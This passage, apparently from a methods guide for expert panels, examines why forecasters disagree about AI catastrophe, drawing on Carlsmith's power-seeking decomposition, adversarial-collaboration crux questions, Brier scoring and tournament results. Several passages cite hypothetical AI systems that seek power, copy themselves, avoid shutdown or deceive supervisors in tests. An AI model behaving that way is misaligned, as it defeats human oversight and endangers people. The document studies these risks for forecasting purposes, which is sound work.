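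Koçak and colleagues applied this method to the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them about AI. They covered nearly all of its first 493 episodes, up to March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the results and produced a final version with 1,943 conclusions. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, and the models identified the premises that conflicted.

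The table shows each type of premise's share of the root conflicts. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if every premise were equally likely to cause a conflict.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Employment | Social relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
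| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |
| Definitions (by subtraction) | 4% (6%) | under 1% (3%) | 7–8% (4%) |

(The 33.4% for values is a share of all conflicts about social relationships, not only of the roots.)

Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly disagreed about what AI will do and what causes what. Facts made up well over a third of their premises but less than a fifth of the root conflicts. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root conflicts were about forecasts, such as whether new jobs will again replace the ones that machines take over. Values seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions, but that comparison rests on only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the excess of conflicts about values and definitions could be due to chance. The models found a real contradiction in only 26% of the opposing pairs in that debate,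 compared with 37% on jobs and 82% on existential risk.

Two doctoral students checked the models' work on 30 interview summaries. In the first check, in November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In the second, which covered the output of June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can extract an argument from a summary, although both checks used the same 30 summaries. The percentages in the table depend on whether the models correctly identified and classified the conflicts between arguments, which the students didn't check.

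The five types also leave out evidential assumptions, the beliefs that matter most on a panel about AI risk. One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun pointed out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy argued that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The models classified this as a conflict over facts, but each man could accept the other's fact. They disagree about whether past technologies are a guide to AI, which is an evidential assumption. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what justifies a belief. An organiser who uses the scheme should add a sixth type for evidential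 assumptions, such as "laboratory tests don't show how a system will behave in use".

### Splitting the scenario into steps

Rationales are often too short to sort. The organiser can then split the scenario into steps and ask for the probability of each one, given that the earlier steps have happened. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who split a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

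| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans and acts towards goals with advanced skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
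| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If panel members fill in the same table, the organiser can see at which step the subgroups' estimates diverge.

Superforecasters' answers in a later project allow such a comparison, though for different steps. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The probabilities of the second and third steps below follow from the groups' median answers, assuming that only powerful AI in wide use could deliberately wipe out humanity.

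| Step, by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 90% | 88% | 1.0 |
| It comes into wide use | 77% | 95% | 1.2 |
| It deliberately causes human extinction | 0.03% | 14% | about 500 |
| All three | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |

These figures are rough, because the medians of separate questions needn't be exactly consistent, but a ratio of 500 would still be large even if the figures were well off. Almost none of the disagreement is about whether powerful AI will arrive.

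Even the agreement about the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on wording. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that the remaining tasks might need people for a long time, as with self-driving cars, and that machines would gain physical abilities much more slowly than mental ones. An organiser who wanted to trace the disagreement further would have to split the third step again, into what goals the AI has, whether it can kill everyone, and whether people stop it in time.

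#### What can go wrong when multiplying

Moderate differences at every step can produce a very large difference in the final estimate. If Ana gives each of six steps a 52% chance and Ben gives each 86%, multiplying yields 2% for her and 40% for him. An organiser looking for a single belief that explains the gap won't find one.

The product is also too low if experts forget to estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail. But if they rely on the same flawed test, the second may have an 80% chance of failing once the first has failed, which makes the chance that both fail 8%.

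The organiser also should not multiply the panel's medians. Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives them 50% each. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's own probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

Splitting a catastrophe into steps describes only one route to it. Several sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project argued that extinction is unlikely because so many things would have to go wrong. A concerned participant replied, in effect, that many things would also have to go right for humanity to survive: "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". If a catastrophe requires six failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%. If humanity needs six successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 47%. The first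 calculation assumes that any one safeguard can prevent a catastrophe, and the second that any one failure can cause one. The organiser should ask the experts which assumption they are making before asking for probabilities.

### Asking what would change a forecast

The organiser can also look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the view of at least one side. A question is useful in expectation only if an expert is unsure of its answer and would revise the forecast on learning it. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this as the question's value of information. Their worked examples follow the formula

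value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here C is the event in the crux question, U is the catastrophe, and P(U|C) is the forecast probability of U if C happens. D measures the size of a move from p to q using base-10 logarithms, which make a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than one from 15% to 15.1%.

Suppose the crux for Ana and Ben is whether, by 2030, independent testers find an AI system that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

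| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find one | 10% | 50% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 11% | 60% |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they don't | 1% | 20% |
| Forecast now | 2% | 40% |
| Value of the question | 0.0056 | 0.037 |
| Highest possible value | 0.043 | 0.292 |
| Share of the highest possible value | 13% | 13% |

For Ben, D(0.6, 0.4) is 0.035 and D(0.2, 0.4) is 0.040, so with an even chance of each, the value is 0.037. The highest possible value is that of a perfect oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Ana has less to learn from the oracle than Ben does because she is already fairly sure the catastrophe won't happen. Relative to each person's highest possible value, the question is equally informative for both.

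A question can be valuable to both experts without bringing them closer. Ana and Ben are 38 points apart now, but would be 49 points apart if testers found such a system and 19 points apart if they didn't. To weigh these outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two experts' probabilities that testers will find one, using the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's odds are 1:9 and Ben's are 1:1, so the mean is 1:3, or 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 49 + 0.75 × 19, or 26.5 points, which is 30% smaller than the current gap.

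This works only because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely the finding is. Each expert's forecasts for the two answers must average out to that expert's current forecast, so if they agreed on the chances, the expected gap would be at least the current 38 points. A question can narrow the gap on average only if at least one side expects the wrong answer. If two subgroups expect the same events but interpret them differently, no crux will score well on this measure.

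### Twenty-two forecasters look for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants to do this together in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the project as a follow-up to an earlier tournament in which experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other. The team later published an article about the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*.

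The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

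For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, with one person from each side. In each call, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best of these into 33 questions that took each participant about ten minutes apiece, and four that took about an hour apiece.

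#### How little the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

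The difference of about 20 percentage points understates the final gap between the groups. In odds, 20% is 0.25 and 0.12% is about 0.0012, so the concerned group's odds were about 208 times the sceptics', down from 333 times at the start. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics would need nearly eight independent findings that each doubled their odds to reach the concerned group's final forecast, and the concerned group would have to find all of them uninformative.

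#### What the best questions showed

The table shows six of the questions, all to be answered by 2030. The multipliers are approximate because they compare each group's median forecast, assuming the event happens, with its starting median of 0.1% or 25%.

| Event | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: odds of catastrophe multiply by | Concerned: chance | Concerned: odds of catastrophe multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
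| Testers find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 10 | 25% | 1 |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 10 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 1 | 20% | 1/5 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 1 | 5% | 1/16 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 2 | 11.5% | 2 |
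| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 1 | 25% | 1 |

The multipliers are the groups' likelihood ratios, given before anyone knew what would happen, so they are the project's most direct measure of each group's assumptions about evidence. The median sceptic would react strongly to a demonstration of dangerous abilities and not at all to a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The median concerned participant would do the opposite. Both groups gave the theoretical solution a 5% chance, so they differed only about what it would mean. Their views of theory may not fully explain this difference, because experts chosen by the concerned side were to decide whether the solution was good enough. The groups would react alike to a war between major powers, and neither median participant would react to faster economic growth,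 a common topic in debates about AI.

The question about testers reduced the disagreement between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if testers report it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
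| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the two chances gives about 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the question would close 5.35% of the disagreement, or 1.22 points. But that percentage comes from a logarithmic measure, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the points directly gives a reduction of about 4.5%.

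Most of this convergence would come from the case where testers haven't found these abilities by the end of 2030, which would make the concerned group slightly less worried. If testers have found them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The gap would narrow by only 0.9 percentage points, but the ratio of the groups' odds would fall from 333 to 33. The "5% of the disagreement" figure alone doesn't show how much this finding could matter to the sceptics.

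#### How the gap depends on the outcome and the deadline

The groups came much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about less extreme outcomes over longer periods.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
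| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The very bad outcomes in the last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe drop in human well-being. The sceptics expected much of the danger to come after 2100. They gave these outcomes a 12% chance between 2100 and 2200, while the concerned participants gave them 3%. The dispute about this century is therefore partly about timing.

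The groups gave similar totals but differed on which outcomes were likely. The sceptics put the chance of a severe drop in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100 at 4%, twice the concerned group's 2%, but their median for deliberate extinction by AI was 600 times lower than the concerned group's. Any forecast for the next thousand years is also mostly guesswork, and many participants on both sides acknowledged this about long-term forecasting in general.

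The definition of the catastrophe also leaves out views that fit neither camp. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome. A question about extinction alone would place this reader closer to the sceptics than their overall concern suggests.

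Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They think these disagreements reflect different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. These are different priors, like Ana's and Ben's when only one of them compares AI with earlier technologies. The crux questions show that the groups also weigh new evidence differently.

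### Other explanations for the stalemate

The sceptics in this project probably did take in the arguments for concern, though some readers of the earlier tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters there never did. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and in a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The evidence that the concerned participants engaged as fully with the sceptics' arguments is weaker. The median concerned participant spent only 31 hours, and the organisers gave the sceptics extra reading and three sessions with AI risk experts. The survey is also limited evidence about either side, because people can summarise an argument well without understanding why anyone finds it convincing.

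Slow changes in belief aren't unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said the question was too complicated for a yes or no answer.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the factor of 208 between the two groups doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two camps may be the ends of a continuous range. Selection could also help explain why so few people changed their minds. The sceptics had been through a tournament designed to encourage persuasion and still ended up below 1%, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade had probably already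 left that group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned participants as good representatives of their side, and someone whose views are about to change is unlikely to be an obvious choice for that. Recruiting people from the middle as well would better show how persuadable experts are.

Poorly chosen cruxes are probably part of the explanation. Six of the questions had no value to the median participant in either group, in some cases because of their wording. For example, both sides considered it important whether AI systems would seek power as a means to other goals, but the median participant in each group got no value from a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of this. One participant thought such behavior was too easy to demonstrate, and another said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging.

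Even the best crux left room for interpretation. One sceptic noted that a system might barely pass the test, and one concerned participant would worry less if testers caught the behaviour in time. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one version of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. As with the "Pragmatic Mitigations" scenario, experts may have different events in mind, so an organiser should ask each one to describe the most likely way for the answer to be yes.

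Even with better questions, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once. The sceptics might change their forecasts much more than any single answer suggests if, within a few years, testers found dangerous abilities, an AI interfered in an election and a developer shut down a system for seeking power.

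For each group, the most valuable question due to resolve by 2030 was whether its own side's authorities would change their minds. At the median, it captured 1.15% of the highest possible value for the sceptics and 2.43% for the concerned participants. This could mean that people hold their views out of loyalty and find arguments for them afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. Either explanation fits the answers, and both make it harder for the two groups to learn from the same source. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all.

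Some of the sceptics' stated reasons can be checked against their other answers. Many argued that killing every human is extremely hard. If that were their main reason, they should have been far more worried about an AI that kills 60% of humanity. Their median rose from 0.1% to 1% for that scenario, but the concerned group's was 32%. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore explains part of the gap, and the sceptics must have had other reasons for most of the rest. Their other answers better support their demand for real-world evidence, since they said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would multiply their odds by ten.

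Values may also matter more to the disagreement than they seem to. Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration as independent evidence that disputes about AI risk aren't mainly moral. But the collaboration's central question was how likely a catastrophe is, which gives people little opportunity to disagree about what is good. Testing whether their values differ would require asking them what to do, or which risks are worth accepting.

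An organiser can test a stated reason without waiting for events by asking the expert to rate the scenario again as if the reason were false. A's main argument was that capable systems hide their plans well, so the organiser could ask how A would rate loss of control if developers could reliably read every system's plans. If A's rating falls from 4 to 2, where D's is now, that belief may well be what divides the subgroups. If A still answers 4, the organiser should ask what else supports the rating.

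## Checking subgroups against outcomes

A, B and C may rate loss of control high because they have noticed something that D, E and F missed, or because all three trust the same misleading laboratory test. Their ratings would look the same either way, but outcomes can be used to distinguish the two explanations if the assumption behind the ratings also has implications for the near future. For example, if AI systems that deceive their supervisors in tests also do so in use, reports of deception should appear about as often as A, B and C expect. If the reports keep falling short of their forecasts, the three probably share an error.

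Recruiting more experts who think like A, B and C won't remove a shared error. If each member's forecast is off by a shared amount plus an independent amount of their own, the average forecast of n members has

expected squared error = shared error² + individual variance / n

If the members of a subgroup share an error of 20 percentage points and each also has an individual error of about 15, the subgroup's average forecast will typically be off by 25 points with one member, 22 with three and 20 with three hundred.

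### Scoring two subgroups

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single question it is

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of questions is the average. Lower is better: perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

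Forecasters get the best expected score by writing the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but writes p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A researcher who believes 5% but writes 20% to alarm officials worsens their expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225.

Suppose the organiser of the invented panel asks about five events that could happen within a year, and averages the forecasts of each subgroup.

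| Event | A–C | D–F | Happened? | Score, A–C | Score, D–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find an AI system copying itself to an outside server | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| A developer withdraws a system that ignored instructions | 40% | 10% | No | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| A large company lets AI agents run a department unsupervised | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Reported losses from AI fraud double | 30% | 70% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.09 |
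| A major bank stops identifying customers by voice | 20% | 50% | No | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.19** | **0.27** |

A, B and C win overall, and D, E and F do slightly worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. But on the two questions about fraud, D, E and F do better, scoring 0.17 against 0.27 for A, B and C. More questions about fraud could have reversed the overall result, so the organiser should choose the questions before seeing any forecasts.

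Forecasters' scores also depend on someone's judgement of what happened. A reviewer writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored machine-learning researchers' 2016 forecasts of AI milestones. The forecasts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when the reviewer reconsidered whether AI had reached two of the milestones.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, the scores for forecasts of 3% and 0.38% differ by less than 0.001. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the event does happen, it separates the two forecasts more sharply, giving 3.5 for 3% and 5.6 for 0.38%, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad score.

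### How many questions a verdict needs

Five questions are far too few to judge which subgroup is more accurate. In the invented example, the result depends on a single event. If the testers had found nothing, A, B and C would have scored 0.23 and D, E and F 0.15.

Real comparisons can be just as fragile. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, compared its own forecasters with a prediction market in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Over 16 races, its forecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The company's forecasters lead in both cases, but the Alaska result changes each score by more than the original gap of 0.015.

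A rough formula shows how many questions it takes. Suppose one subgroup always forecasts q, the other always forecasts p, and the events really do happen with frequency q. For the expected difference between their Brier scores to be twice its standard error, the organiser needs about

n = 16 × q(1 − q) / (p − q)²

independent questions.

| Accurate forecast | Other forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
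| 40% | 2% | 27 |
| 25% | 10% | 133 |
| 3% | 0.38% | about 680 |

Even with this many questions, the comparison would reach significance at the usual 5% level only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about twice as many questions. These numbers are only a rough guide, because questions on which the subgroups agree don't help show which is more accurate, and real forecasts vary from question to question. The last row is especially rough because such events are so rare.

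When two groups are about equally good, hundreds of questions may not be enough to show which is better. In a tournament between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the differences may be noise even after 297 scored questions. In the next round, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time.

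The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. One unexpectedly good model can beat the forecasts on several tests at once. If the results of n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 38 questions are worth about eight.

Collecting enough outcomes can take years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions written from 2019 onwards had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. An organiser who wants results within a year needs questions that resolve within that time, and these tend to be less directly related to the catastrophe the panel was set up to study.

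### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

An organiser can avoid a long wait for outcomes by asking forecasters about things the organiser already knows or can soon look up. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, presented a method based on this idea in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). He called it the classical model because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing.

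Experts answer a set of "seed" questions, often ten or more, about quantities in their field. For each quantity they give a median, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The organiser then counts how many true values fell in each range.

| Ten seed questions | Below the low figure | Low figure to median | Median to high figure | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
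|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert with wide ranges | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expert with narrow ranges | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. The score in the last column is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. The weight is

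weight = calibration score × information score

and an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all. Calibration dominates. If the second expert in the table were three times as informative as the first, the first would still get about 100 times the weight.

Critics dispute whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions improves the answers to other questions. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that testing the weights on the same questions used to set them overstates the method's accuracy. When he set the weights using some of the questions and tested them on the rest, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that performance weights beat equal weights on held-out questions in most of 33 later studies.

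The later evidence is better, and it makes the method worth considering where good seeds exist. But even held-back seeds are chosen because they have answers, and they usually resemble the other seeds. For an AI panel, the seeds might be benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI), company revenues or numbers of reported incidents. An expert who is overconfident about these may well be overconfident about catastrophes too, but knowing how fast scores rise doesn't necessarily help anyone judge whether a system will escape control.

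Forecasters' calibration can vary considerably even among questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers and worried about AI. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, but only 58% of the ranges for the revenue of three AI companies. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Since so many revenue forecasts were too low, weighting respondents by their answers on the machine-learning problems would probably not have helped much.

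### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to compare subgroups' forecasts of existential risk, ran from June to the end of October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, since the tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately.

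The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The experts' odds were about eight times the superforecasters'. But the groups overlapped, since at least two domain experts answered below 1%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Over four months of discussion, neither group materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share good arguments. The discussion therefore couldn't show whether the specialists overestimated the risk or the superforecasters underestimated it.

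### What had come true by 2025

Some of the tournament's other questions could help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

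| Result that came true | Superforecasters had given it | Domain experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If we score the table as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, so each group would have done much better by answering 50% to every question.

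How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If all four followed from a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the factor is only between 2 and 4. The true factor must lie between these extremes, probably nearer the lower end, because the same few models improved on everything.

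On green technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. These were probably different experts from the ones who forecast AI. Still, the pattern would fit a tendency among specialists to overestimate how fast their own field will change, which happened to bring the AI experts closer to the truth because AI did change fast.

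Over all 38 questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is well within chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who expects the world to stay as it is will score well on such questions, which could hide a real difference in how well the groups understand faster changes.

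The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, as one would expect if many individual errors cancel out. The errors about AI didn't cancel out, because both groups erred in the same direction.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, which the tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn from it.

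These results make a strong link between accuracy and concern unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. If a third of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and concern would be measured as only 0.25 × √(1/3), or 0.14, which is within that range.

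### How the expert panel's forecasts have turned out

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of 339 experts about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Few of the questions have formally resolved, but events have already overtaken several forecasts.

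In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

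A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 was a smaller step forward than the individual scores suggest. It still reached the level experts had forecast for 2030 about five years early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The institute warns that the set of problems changes, which may explain the difference.

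The panel did better on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to the panel in April 2026, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Because that result was already close to the December forecast, the forecast is probably too low, but it could still turn out much closer than the forecast of the programming score.

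LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to Todd, a member of the panel, an AI system seems to have solved one, on the motion of fluids, in September 2026. He had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof.

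A 10% forecast isn't refuted when the event happens, because such events should happen one time in ten. The forecasters' reasons are more informative than the number. Those with low estimates often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027 was about 9%. Those with high estimates often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind, an AI company, that it was close to solving one. The forecasters with low estimates either didn't mention this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. The two groups made different assumptions about what counts as good evidence, and this is a rare case where an outcome bears on those assumptions. If the proof holds up, it is a reason to take AI companies' technical claims seriously, though it is only one outcome.

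Some forecasts were about right, and others were too high. In the AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of fixing real software faults, the forecasters expected 88% and the best system reached 80.9%. They also expected public concern about AI to reach about three times the level it did. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

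The forecasters who expected the fastest progress made the opposite mistake and overestimated its speed. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then reach superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score their own scenario and find that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Someone who believed the scenario might still have come closer to the actual pace than the median superforecaster.

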